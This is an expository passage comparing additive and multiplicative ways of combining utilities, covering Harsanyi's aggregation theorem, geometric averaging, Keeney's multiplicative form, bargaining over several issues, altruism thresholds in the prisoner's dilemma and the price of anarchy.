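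Epstein and Segal also replace independence with a weaker axiom. If two lotteries are equally good, mixing them in proportions of one third and two thirds must be as good as mixing them in proportions of two thirds and one third. Together with a preference for randomizing between equally good options about which people disagree, this leads to quadratic objectives, which add up multiples of people's expected utilities, of their squares and of their pairwise products. For two people, these include:

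λ·(u1² + u2²) + 2·u1·u2

When λ is 0, this expression ranks lotteries in the same order as the ex ante product. As λ approaches 1, the expression approaches the square of the sum, which ranks lotteries in the same order as the sum. The ex ante product of three or more utilities doesn't satisfy the weaker axiom.

The solution answers the charge of inconsistency, but it requires the planner to choose a date from which to count chances. If she counts from before birth, she may agree with Harsanyi that a natural lottery has already taken place. If she counts from today, she may want to toss a coin. Epstein and Segal do not specify the date, so two planners with identical formulas could disagree about whether to hold a lottery.

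### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among lotteries. According to Sen, the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up. Weymark argues, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) explain in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, that expected utility numbers are only a convenient way to represent preferences. The cubes of everyone's expected utilities would represent the same preferences, but the planner's objective would no longer be a sum of the new numbers.

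This objection could turn Harsanyi's theorem into an argument for multiplying. Suppose each person's utility, in Harsanyi's sense, is the logarithm of their welfare. Each person is then indifferent between a welfare of 3 and a coin toss between 9 and 1. A planner who adds these utilities is adding logarithms of welfare, so she ranks sure outcomes by the product of people's welfare. If the numbers in the original example measure welfare, both people value the coin toss at 3, so they prefer (4, 4), and a planner who chooses it goes against neither person's preference.

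Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude toward inequality with the right attitude toward risk. If one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more welfare on average, the planner should add welfare. If it is right to be cautious about one's own welfare, she should give priority to the worse off, and multiplying is one way to do so.

The philosopher John Broome calls the first of these views Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that an equal chance of doubling a person's welfare or reducing it to zero is as good for them as keeping what they have. Few people would find this plausible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defense. Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out as the symmetrical choice. But this is a weak reason to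 accept a gamble that seems reckless.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues that the early utilitarians had no exact scale of welfare that Harsanyi's could fail to match. Saying that one person's gain is twice another's is like saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could refer to height, surface area or volume. On her view, Harsanyi was entitled to define the scale using lotteries, and the rest of the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". If she is right, "add welfare" and "multiply welfare" may be the same policy on two scales, and the theorem can't support one over the other until someone fixes the scale.

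Fleurbaey and Mongin try to do without a definition. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has a separate measure of welfare and ranks sure outcomes by its total. If this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, and people's utilities can vary enough independently of one another, the welfare measure must match the utilities that people's choices among lotteries reveal, apart from its unit and zero. Any other planner who meets the conditions must then maximize a weighted sum of welfare. This shows that a utilitarian can consistently accept Harsanyi's framework. But if the planner instead ranks sure outcomes by the product of people's welfare levels, a parallel argument leads to the conclusion that utility is the logarithm of welfare.

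### Averaging geometrically

Some critics of expected utility would multiply across possible outcomes as well as across people. The geometric average of a lottery uses probabilities as exponents:

G = u1^p1 · u2^p2 · ...

Here u1 and u2 are one person's utilities in different outcomes, and p1 and p2 are the probabilities. A coin toss between utilities of 9 and 1 has a geometric average of 3 and an ordinary average of 5.

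The main argument for multiplying comes from repeated bets. Suppose a gambler stakes all his wealth on each toss of a coin that multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. His expected wealth grows by 5 percent per toss. But one head and one tail multiply his wealth by 0.9, so after 50 of each he has about half a percent of what he started with. The Kelly criterion, a rule that professional gamblers and investors use, avoids such ruin by choosing the stake with the highest geometric average of wealth. In the long run, it almost certainly outperforms any substantially different strategy.

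Geometric averaging also fits many people's reactions to extreme gambles. A planner who maximizes the expected number of good lives would accept a 51 percent chance of creating a second populated Earth in exchange for a 49 percent chance of destroying this one. A planner who maximizes the geometric average would refuse, because the geometric average of that gamble is 0. Geometric averaging also discourages chasing tiny chances of vast rewards. Suppose someone with a utility of 4 could give up 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize. Maximizing expected utility, they would accept if the prize were worth a little over a million. Maximizing the geometric average, they would accept only if its value were a number with about 125,000 digits.

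The method also removes the conflict between ex ante and ex post for a planner who multiplies. If both people in the coin example average geometrically, each values the toss at 3, so the ex ante product is 9. The ex post product is 9 on both heads and tails, so its geometric average is also 9. The two agree because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. When all utilities are positive, this is Harsanyi's theorem applied to the logarithms of the utilities.

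The weighted product has problems when some outcome is worth 0. Any chance of that outcome, however small, makes the whole lottery worth 0, so a near-certain fortune ranks below a sure 0.01. This violates continuity and makes all lotteries with any chance of 0 equally good. If a planner averages the number of survivors geometrically, she would rather save 500 of a thousand people, chosen at random, than accept a 51 percent chance of saving everyone and a 49 percent chance of saving nobody, even though the second option gives each person a better chance of surviving.

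Rankings by geometric average also depend on amounts that the decision doesn't affect. A sure 4 beats a coin toss between 9 and 1, by 4 to 3, but adding 10 to every outcome makes the coin toss win, by 14.46 to 14. People who can pool their risks would do badly by averaging geometrically. If thousands of people each tossed such a coin for some resource and shared the results equally, each would get about 5, but geometric averaging would lead them all to choose the sure 4.

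The argument from repeated bets is sound for wealth that a gambler reinvests. It doesn't show that anyone should average utility geometrically, because an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would place the same bets.

### Keeney's multiplicative form

Decision analysts use a formula that covers both rules and the ground between them. Ralph Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions under which a utility function with several attributes, such as cost and safety, has either an additive form or this one:

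1 + kU = (1 + k·k1·u1) · (1 + k·k2·u2) · ...

Each attribute's utility u_i runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and so does the overall utility U. The constant k_i is the value of U when attribute i is at its best and all the others are at their worst. Setting every utility to 1 determines k. For two attributes, this gives:

k = (1 − k1 − k2)/(k1·k2)

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2

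The formula holds under utility independence, which means that preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the level of the other. Changing u2 can then only shift or stretch U as a function of u1, so U must be a straight-line function of u1 for any fixed u2. If the same holds with the attributes reversed, U must be the sum of a constant and multiples of u1, u2 and u1·u2. The values of U at the four extreme combinations determine the constant and the multiples.

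A person's preference between two coin tosses determines the sign of k. The first toss gives the best or the worst of both attributes, and the second gives the best of one and the worst of the other.

| k1 and k2 | k | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 each | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

When k is positive, the attributes are complements in the Edgeworth–Pareto sense, and the decision maker would rather risk getting neither than be sure of getting only one. When k is negative, they are substitutes, and she prefers to be sure of one. When the k_i add up to 1, she is indifferent between these options and the form is additive. As k1 and k2 approach 0, k grows without limit and U approaches the product u1·u2.

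These are the same kinds of coin toss as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. If u1 and u2 belong to two different people, each person has an even chance of utility 1 in both tosses, so a planner who respects unanimity must be indifferent between them, and k must be 0. This argument doesn't apply if u1 and u2 belong to one person, who may care whether the good outcomes come together. Keeney's form therefore suits a single decision maker with several aims better than a planner serving several people. Keeney applied it to a problem with six attributes, the development of Mexico City's airport facilities. His conditions are practical to check because each involves only tradeoffs between two attributes or gambles on one.

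### Negotiating over several issues

The form of people's utilities can also determine how a group should combine them. Bossert and Peters (1998), in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice*, study bargains over several issues, such as a union and an employer negotiating over wages and the number of jobs. They require the agreement to be efficient and the result on each issue to depend only on people's preferences about that issue. If each person's utility is a sum over the issues, the agreement must, under a mild technical condition, maximize a weighted sum of the negotiators' utilities, and if each person's utility is a product over the issues, it must maximize a weighted product.

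For example, suppose two people must choose between utilities of (9, 1) and (4, 4) on one issue, and between (1, 9) and (4, 4) on another. If each person's overall utility is the sum of their utilities on the two issues, adding on each issue separately selects (9, 1) and (1, 9), which gives both people 10. Multiplying on each issue separately selects (4, 4) twice, which gives both only 8, because neither person gives way on the issue where the other has more to gain.

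If each person's overall utility is instead the product of their utilities on the two issues, choosing (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives both people 9, while choosing (4, 4) twice gives both 16. Choosing the option with the largest product on each issue now leads to the better agreement, which also has the largest overall product. Someone who adds overall utilities can't settle the issues separately. If (1, 9) is chosen on the second issue, choosing (4, 4) on the first gives the larger total, but if (4, 4) is chosen on the second, choosing (9, 1) on the first does.

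Negotiators whose utilities have the right form can therefore settle one issue at a time without losing anything. In the multiplicative case, any lotteries used to settle the issues must also be independent of one another. For example, if each issue's utility runs from 0 to 1 and a single coin toss gives someone either the best outcome on both issues or the worst on both, the expected product is 1/2, but the product of the two separate expectations is 1/4. Bossert and Peters also assume that all the negotiators have utilities of the same form, so their results don't cover bargaining between a union that treats wages and jobs as complements and an employer that adds up costs.

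## Games in which players care about each other's payoffs

Selfish players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but players who care enough about each other may cooperate. Suppose each player maximizes either a weighted sum, own + α·other, or a weighted product, whose log is log own + α·log other. Either objective can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. The product does so at a lower α, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium up to a higher α.

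### Two thresholds

By convention, a lone defector gets T, two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each and a lone cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. In the earlier table these payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if neither player wants to defect alone. A player who adds payoffs values mutual cooperation at R + αR and defecting alone at T + αS, so he keeps cooperating if:

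α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

This cooperation threshold is the defector's gain divided by the other player's loss. Mutual defection is an equilibrium if neither player wants to cooperate alone, which is worth S + αT to him, compared with P + αP for defecting. He keeps defecting if:

α ≤ (P − S)/(T − P)

Taylor and Nowak (2007) derive both thresholds in *Transforming the Dilemma*, in a study of how cooperation evolves among relatives. The concern weight in that study is the players' average genetic relatedness.

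For players who multiply, logarithms replace the payoffs:

cooperation threshold = log(T/R)/log(R/S)

defection threshold = log(P/S)/log(T/P)

Xu and colleagues, who also trained learning agents on both kinds of objective, derive this cooperation threshold but not the defection threshold.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both thresholds are 0.5 for players who add. Below 0.5 they defect whatever the other does, and above it they cooperate whatever the other does. For players who multiply, the cooperation threshold is about 0.26 and the defection threshold is 1. Between these values they are in a coordination game, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does. The table shows player 1's objective at α = 0.4:

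| Player 1 | Player 2 | own + 0.4·other | own · other^0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 4.2 | 4.66 |
| defects | cooperates | 4.4 | 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 2.6 | 1.74 |
| defects | defects | 2.8 | 2.64 |

The thresholds differ in these directions in every prisoner's dilemma with positive payoffs. The logarithm is concave, meaning that its curve gets flatter as payoffs rise. Its slope at R is 1/R, so its average slope is lower than that between R and T and higher between S and R:

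log(T/R)/(T − R) < 1/R < log(R/S)/(R − S)

Rearranging the outer terms shows that the cooperation threshold is lower for the product than for the sum. The same argument at P gives:

log(T/P)/(T − P) < 1/P < log(P/S)/(P − S)

The defection threshold is therefore higher for the product. Any other concave function would give the same two results, so they hold for every CES function with r < 1. At r = 1/2, for example, the thresholds are 0.37 and 0.71.

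Multiplying has both effects because it gives extra weight to whoever ends up with S. It therefore discourages a player from defecting against a cooperator, which would leave the cooperator with S, and from cooperating with a defector, which would leave the player himself with S.

Xu and colleagues describe their threshold as the exact degree of concern that makes cooperation individually rational. But at α = 0.4, cooperation is rational only for a player who expects the other to cooperate. Two players who already defect, and gradually come to care about each other, would have no reason to stop defecting until α reached 1. If P² is greater than T·S, they would keep defecting even at α = 1. For example, if P is 2.5 instead of 2, they would have no reason to stop until α reached 1.95.

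The cooperation threshold is less problematic. It is at most 1 if T·S ≤ R², which Xu and colleagues say holds for standard payoffs. In fact, this condition follows from their definition of a social dilemma, which requires 2R > T + S, because the product of two numbers is never larger than the square of their average.

### Which game the players end up in

Taylor and Nowak show that the order of the sum's two thresholds depends on whether R + P is larger than T + S. If it is larger, there is a range of α in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If it is smaller, there is a range in which neither is an equilibrium, and one player cooperates while the other defects. If the two totals are equal, as with 4, 3, 2 and 1, the thresholds coincide. This happens whenever cooperating means giving up c so that the other player gains b. Both thresholds are then c/b, as in Hamilton's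 rule in biology. In the example, c is 1 and b is 2.

The same algebra applied to logarithms compares R·P with T·S. If R + P is at least T + S, then R·P is greater than T·S. Players who multiply therefore have a coordination range in every game where players who add either have one or have thresholds that coincide.

The two rules can also lead to opposite kinds of game. Suppose the payoffs are 6, 4, 2 and 1, and α is 0.5. If the other player cooperates, a player who adds values defecting at 6.5 and cooperating at 6. If the other player defects, he values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 3. He therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and the equilibria are the two outcomes in which only one player defects. A player who multiplies wants to do the same as the other. He values cooperating at 8 and defecting at 6 if the other cooperates, and defecting at 2.83 and cooperating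 at 2.45 if the other defects.

A lasting defection equilibrium can be useful when the game repeats, because players may sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection, and this threat is credible only if mutual defection is an equilibrium. At α = 0.28 in the same game, neither rule makes cooperation an equilibrium of a single round. Players who multiply can still make the threat credibly, but players who add can't, because each would rather cooperate against a defector than carry it out. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, find that additive altruism can make repeated cooperation easier or harder, because it reduces both the temptation to defect and the severity of punishments.

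The thresholds also apply to milder dilemmas. In the game of chicken, S is at least as large as P, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium. If T, R, S and P are 4, 3, 2 and 1, players who add need an α of 1 to cooperate, and players who multiply need about 0.71. In a stag hunt, R is at least as large as T, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even for selfish players, and Xu and colleagues point out that taking logarithms preserves it. The difficulty in a stag hunt is leaving mutual defection, and players who multiply need more concern for each other to do so than players who add.

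The product's thresholds all depend on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff in the 4, 3, 2, 1 game leaves the sum's thresholds at 0.5 but moves the product's to 0.44 and 0.56, which makes the coordination range much narrower. Subtracting 1 instead widens the range to every α above 0. A lone cooperator then gets 0, so players who multiply want to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest payoff before taking logarithms, which would produce this case in every prisoner's dilemma. Their derivation of the threshold leaves out the subtraction and assumes positive payoffs.

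Changing the units of one player's payoffs changes the α each player needs to cooperate under the sum, but not under the product. If player 1's payoffs triple, player 1 needs an α of 1.5 under the sum and player 2 needs only 1/6.

### Gifts of any size

The coordination game arises because players must give everything or nothing. Suppose instead that each player can give any amount x from 0 to 1, and the other receives twice that amount. Each player's payoff is then:

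2 − x_own + 2·x_other

When each player gives either 0 or 1, the payoffs match the original table. If a player adds utilities, each unit he gives subtracts 1 from his weighted sum and adds 2α, so he gives everything if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, whatever the other player does.

A player who multiplies gives until the other's payoff is 2α times his own. Solving for his gift gives:

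x_own = (4α − 2 + (1 + 4α)·x_other)/(2 + 2α)

If the result is below 0 he gives nothing, and if it is above 1 he gives everything. Subtracting the other player's gift from both sides shows whether he gives more or less than the other:

x_own − x_other = (2α − 1)·(2 + x_other)/(2 + 2α)

When α is below 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, so each player wants to give less than the other unless the other gives nothing. They can't both give less than each other, so the only equilibrium is for both to give nothing. When α is above 0.5, each wants to give more than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to give everything. When α is 0.5, each wants to match the other's gift, so any pair of equal gifts is an equilibrium. Both rules therefore switch at α = 0.5.

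The two objectives still lead to different behavior before giving reaches zero. At α = 0.4, a player who adds stops giving immediately, while a player who multiplies responds to a gift of 1 with about 0.79. If both players multiply, the other's best response to 0.79 is 0.59, and the next responses are 0.40, 0.23, 0.07 and 0. The gifts are strategic complements, since each player gives more when the other does, but giving still falls to zero because each player returns less than they received.

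The rules agree about the equilibrium because both accept the same tradeoff when payoffs are equal, and a small change from equal gifts leaves payoffs nearly equal. Switching from 1 to 0 in a single step turns (3, 3) into (4, 1), where the rules disagree strongly. Restricting gifts to multiples of some minimum step shows how the coordination range shrinks:

| Smallest step | Full giving is an equilibrium from | No giving is an equilibrium up to |
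|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 1/4 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 1/10 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| any amount | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So whether multiplying creates a coordination problem depends on the choices available. Two countries deciding whether to join a treaty may face one, but two neighbors deciding how many hours to help each other probably don't.

### Random choices

Players can also randomize between the options in an all-or-nothing choice. The result then depends on whether they maximize the average of own · other^α or the average of its logarithm. The two objectives rank sure outcomes identically, so they give the same equilibria when players don't randomize.

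In a mixed equilibrium, where players randomize, each player must be indifferent on average between his moves. The probabilities therefore depend on whether players maximize the average of the product or the average of its logarithm. At α = 0.4, a player who maximizes the average of own · other^0.4 gains 0.66 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 0.90 by cooperating with a defector, so he is indifferent if the other cooperates with probability 0.58. With logarithms, the gain is 0.15 and the loss is 0.42, and the probability rises to 0.73. In both cases the game has a mixed equilibrium in which both players cooperate with that probability. A player who thinks the other is 65 percent likely to cooperate would cooperate if he maximizes the average product and defect if he maximizes the average logarithm.

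Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that the only transformations acting on each payoff separately that preserve the equilibria of every game are those that multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and add amounts that depend only on the other players' moves. Other transformations can still preserve the equilibria of a particular game. For instance, selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma still defect when their payoffs are replaced by logarithms, because defecting is better against either move.

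Even Tewolde's safe transformations can change what caring players do if they are applied to the payoffs before concern is added. Suppose each player gets an extra 1 whenever the other cooperates. A selfish player's choices stay the same, because he can't affect his own bonus. But cooperating now benefits the other player by 3 instead of 2, so the weighted sum's threshold for cooperating falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

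Players may also apply the product ex ante, to expected payoffs. In the 4, 3, 2, 1 game, a player who cooperates with probability x has the same effect on both expected payoffs as one who gives x. The game is then identical to the one with gifts of any size, so it has no coordination range. At α = 0.4, the game has three equilibria if the players average the product ex post, but only mutual defection if they multiply expected payoffs.

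### The trap at zero

At α = 1 all players share a single objective, but if that objective is the product of their payoffs, they can still get stuck when several of them are at 0. Suppose two players start with nothing and each can give one unit to the other without losing anything. If neither gives, the product is 0. If only one gives, the payoffs are 0 and 1, and the product is still 0. Neither player can raise the product alone, so giving nothing is an equilibrium, even though both would get 1 if both gave. It would not be an equilibrium if the players maximized the sum, because the first gift raises the sum from 0 to 1.

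The trap can remain even when most people give. Suppose ten people sit in a circle and each can give one unit to the person on the left. If eight give, two people still have nothing, and neither of the two who don't give can raise the product by giving alone.

However, giving would not lower the product either, so neither player has a reason to avoid it. If the two players had started with 0.01 each, one gift would have raised the product from 0.0001 to 0.0101, and both would have given. The trap is therefore more a reason to choose a lower zero point than to abandon the product.

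Players who maximize a weighted sum can also get stuck at a bad outcome when no player can raise anyone's payoff by switching alone. Apt and Schäfer give an example in which two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither has a reason to switch, whatever α is and whichever formula they use. Alger and Weibull contrast altruists with moralists, who give some weight to what they would get if the other player acted as they do. A moralist would switch to A in this game, because he would get 1 if the other player did the same.

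### How much concern a game requires

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level measures the concern that players need under the sum, but as a fraction of total welfare added to each player's payoff. Total welfare includes the player's own payoff, so with two players and a fraction a, each maximizes (1 + a)·own + a·other, and his concern weight α is a/(1 + a). The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a selfishness level of 1, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

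To calculate the level, Apt and Schäfer take each deviation that would benefit a player and divide the player's gain by the resulting loss in total welfare. They call this ratio the appeal factor. In the example, defecting from mutual cooperation gains the defector 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the ratio is 1. The selfishness level is the largest such ratio at the welfare optimum. If there are several optima, they find the largest ratio at each and take the smallest of these, counting only optima from which no player would gain by moving alone to another optimum.

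Their results for larger groups depend on how the benefits of cooperation spread. In an n-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator pays c and gives b to everyone else. In a public goods game, players contribute any part of a budget to a fund, which a central authority multiplies and divides equally. The table converts Apt and Schäfer's levels into concern weights, for c = 1, b = 2 and a fund that doubles contributions:

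| Players | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/18 | 4/9 |

A cooperator in a larger prisoner's dilemma gives up the same payoff to help more people, so a little concern for each of them is enough. In the public goods game, the fund's total benefit stays at 2 per unit contributed as the group grows, but the contributor gets back a smaller share.

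In the public goods game, players who multiply need the same weights to contribute fully as players who add, because contributions can take any size and equal contributions give equal payoffs. In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each player must cooperate fully or not at all. If everyone starts with 2, full cooperation is an equilibrium for players who multiply once the weight reaches about 0.051, slightly below the 1/18 needed by players who add. Full defection also remains an equilibrium for players who multiply up to a weight of 0.11.

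Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction of a shared resource and gets a payoff equal to that fraction times the fraction left unused. Total welfare is largest when the players together take half of the resource. From there, a player who takes slightly more gains much more than the total falls, so no finite selfishness level removes the temptation. Apt and Schäfer conclude that players can't reach the optimum by sharing in total welfare. In terms of concern weights, only α = 1 is enough.

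With two players, each takes 1/(3 + α) of the commons in the symmetric equilibrium, whether they add or multiply utilities. This is a third each for selfish players and a quarter each at α = 1. If players add at α = 1, any division of the half they take together is an equilibrium, whereas if they multiply, the only equilibrium in which both get something is an equal split.

A game's selfishness level depends on whether *some* equilibrium is optimal, not on whether all are. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal but found this unpromising, partly because the selfishness level would then be infinite even in games as simple as the one with A and B. They left welfare functions other than the sum for future work. Their choice hides the main problem with the product. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them seems to halve the concern players need for each other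 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0.5 to 0.26, when only some equilibrium has to be optimal, but it doubles the concern they need when every equilibrium has to be.

Peterson measures cooperation differently, using subset team games, in which every group of players has its own utility for each outcome. A player's altruistic contribution is how much joining a team raises the others' utility. The competitive contribution is the team's utility minus the others' utility once the player has joined. If mutual defection counts as working apart and a team's utility is the sum of its members' payoffs, each player in the 4, 3, 2, 1 game has an altruistic contribution of 3 − 2 = 1 and a competitive contribution of 6 − 3 = 3. If the team's utility were instead the geometric mean of its members' payoffs, the competitive contribution would be 3 − 3 = 0, while the altruistic contribution would still be 1.

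Peterson argues that teamwork can flourish when both contributions are positive, though a player may still gain by defecting. The measure doesn't reflect the size of that gain because it uses only R and P. Raising T from 4 to 100 would not change either contribution. The measure is more informative about who would leave a team altogether. In one of Peterson's examples, a team's output is the total resources its members supply, raised to the power 1.5, and the members divide that output equally. Someone who supplies a quarter of the resources would do better alone once the team has more than eight members.

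### Caring about utilities instead of payoffs

People who care about a friend usually want the friend to be happy, and the friend's happiness may depend in turn on theirs. Suppose two players have payoffs f and g, and each adds a times the other's *utility* to his own payoff:

U1 = f + a·U2

U2 = g + a·U1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

U1 = (f + a·g)/(1 − a²)

When a is below 1, the denominator is a positive constant and does not affect player 1's choices. He acts as if he cared about player 2's payoff with weight a, so none of the thresholds change. With a = 1/2 and payoffs of 3 each, the mutual concern only rescales both utilities from 4.5 to 6.

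The multiplicative version is U1 = f·U2^a and U2 = g·U1^a. Taking logarithms makes the equations linear, and the solution is:

log U1 = (log f + a·log g)/(1 − a²)

Players who multiply therefore also keep the same thresholds. If a = 1/2 and each payoff is 3, each utility is 9, since 3 times the square root of 9 is 9.

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) allows the two players to have different weights, a and b, and requires a·b to be below 1. Otherwise the effects of each player's utility on the other's would build up without limit. If both weights were 2 and both payoffs were 3, the additive equations would give both players a utility of −3, and raising their payoffs would make them worse off.

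In larger groups, caring about utilities does change behavior. If each of n players adds a times everyone else's utility to his own payoff, solving the equations shows that he acts as if he cared about each other player's payoff with weight:

α = a/(1 − (n − 2)·a)

This requires (n − 1)·a to be below 1. With two players, α equals a. With three, a weight of 1/4 on utilities is equivalent to a weight of 1/3 on payoffs, because player 1 cares about player 2, who also cares about player 3. In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, a weight of 1/26 on each other person's utility is enough for cooperation under the sum, whereas a weight on payoffs has to be 1/18. The same conversion holds for players who multiply, with payoffs and utilities replaced by their logarithms.

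Heifetz and colleagues prove that when players affect each other only through their feelings about each other's happiness, every equilibrium is on the Pareto frontier, provided the feelings are not explosive. For example, if two friends each choose their own hobbies, the best thing each can do for both of them is to choose the one he enjoys most. The result also holds for people who moderately resent each other. It does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's move directly changes the other's payoff, so two players can care about each other's happiness and still defect.

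## How much welfare self-interested play loses

Selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma get less than they could, and the price of anarchy measures how much less. It is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that self-interested play loses no welfare, and a value of 2 means that it can halve welfare. This ratio depends on whether welfare is the sum or the product of the players' utilities.

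### The prisoner's dilemma in two units

In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, the only equilibrium among selfish players is mutual defection, while mutual cooperation has both the largest sum and the largest product. The price of anarchy is 6/4, or 1.5, for the sum and 9/4, or 2.25, for the product. The product gives a larger ratio only because it counts the same proportional loss once for each player. The geometric mean falls from 3 to 2, so its ratio is also 1.5. If ten players each lost a third of their payoff, the ratio would be 1.5 for the geometric mean and about 58 for the plain product, so only the geometric mean is suitable for comparison with the sum.

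Now suppose player 1's payoffs are written in units a third as large, which triples them:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9, 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Only player 1 defects | 12, 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Only player 2 defects | 3, 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Both defect | 6, 2 | 8 | 12 |

Both players still defect, because neither player's preferences have changed. But the largest sum is now at the outcome where only player 1 defects, so the sum's price of anarchy rises to 13/8, or 1.625, and would approach 2 if player 1's unit kept shrinking. The product's price of anarchy stays at 9/4 (now 27/12). Shilov and colleagues use this game to argue that the usual price of anarchy partly measures the modeler's choice of units, a criticism that applies only when the units are arbitrary.

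Both figures depend on the zero point. Adding 10 to every payoff changes nobody's behavior, but it lowers the price of anarchy to about 1.08 for both the sum (26/24) and the geometric mean (13/12). A planner who adds utilities can rank outcomes without choosing a zero, but she needs one to say what proportion of welfare the players lose.

### Two ways to prove a bound

Calculating the price of anarchy directly requires finding every equilibrium, which is impractical in large games. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden developed a method called smoothness that avoids this for the sum, and Shilov and colleagues adapt it to the product. Both versions are based on what would happen if each player, starting from an equilibrium s, switched alone to her move in the best outcome s*. Let d_i be player i's payoff after such a switch, and let the exponents w_i add up to 1.

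| Step | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| No player gains by switching alone | u_i ≥ d_i | u_i ≥ d_i |
| Combine the players | W(s) ≥ d1 + d2 + ... | W(s) ≥ d1^w1 · d2^w2 · ... |
| Apply the smoothness condition | d1 + d2 + ... ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s) | d1^w1 · d2^w2 · ... ≥ W(s*)^λ · W(s)^(1−λ) / Λ |
| Solve for the ratio W(s*)/W(s) | at most (1 + μ)/λ | at most Λ^(1/λ) |

The first two steps hold in any game. The third depends on the game and has to hold for every pair of outcomes, not only for equilibria. The numbers λ, μ and Λ describe how much the other players' current moves can reduce the payoff from switching. Tripling player 1's payoffs may change the best λ and μ for the sum. In the product's condition, the exponents λ and 1 − λ add up to 1, so tripling those payoffs multiplies both sides by the same factor and the condition still holds.

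In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches alone from mutual defection to cooperation gets 1. The sum's condition is then 2 ≥ 6λ − 4μ, and no other pair of outcomes gives a stricter one. The largest λ allowed is 1/3 when μ = 0, which gives a bound of 3, and 1 when μ = 1, which gives a bound of 2. As μ grows, the bound approaches the true value of 1.5. For the geometric mean, the condition is 1 ≥ 3^λ · 2^(1−λ)/Λ, which gives a bound of 1.5 · 2^(1/λ). Shilov and colleagues limit λ to at most 1, so their method proves only that the loss is at most a factor of 3. The four steps in the table also hold for larger λ, and at λ = 10 the bound is 1.61. A λ above 1 gives W(s) a negative exponent, which corresponds to the negative term −μ·W(s) in the sum's condition.

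Smoothness proofs for the sum also cover coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over outcomes in which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to a single move. Players can reach them by learning from repeated play, as long as nobody would have done better in the long run by always making the same move. The proof extends to these equilibria simply by taking averages at each step, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

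The proof for the product also needs the inequality that the geometric mean of several averages is at least the average of the geometric means. Shilov and colleagues use it to extend their bound to coarse correlated equilibria when λ = 1, with the product applied ex ante, to expected payoffs. Applied this way, the product can rank a lottery above every certain outcome. Suppose two players each choose one of two resources, worth 4 and 1 to a player who uses them alone, and sharing a resource cuts its value to each player to a quarter. If a coin toss decides who gets the better resource, both players expect 2.5, and neither would gain by always choosing the better one. The ex ante geometric mean is 2.5, compared with 2 for the best certain outcome. A planner who multiplies ex post would value the coin toss at only 2, and the extended bound gives her no guarantee.

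### Crowded resources

Shilov and colleagues apply their method to games in which each player chooses one resource, such as a server, and gets less from it the more crowded it is. Players can have different sizes, which also serve as their weights in the product. If doubling the load on a resource never reduces its value to a player by more than a factor of 2^p, and other increases are similarly limited, the price of anarchy is at most 2^p. For p = 1, which allows payoffs inversely proportional to load, self-interested play at most halves the geometric mean.

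The resource that a player uses in the best outcome has some load o there and some load k in the equilibrium. If only this player moved to it, its load would be at most k + o, since her own size is part of o. She would then get at least (o/(k + o))^p times what she gets in the best outcome, and in equilibrium she already gets at least as much as she would by moving. The average of (k + o)/o over all players, weighted by size, is at most 2, because each resource used in the best outcome contributes k + o to the total, and the k's and the o's each add up to at most the combined size of all players. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the players' combined loss is at most a factor of 2^p.

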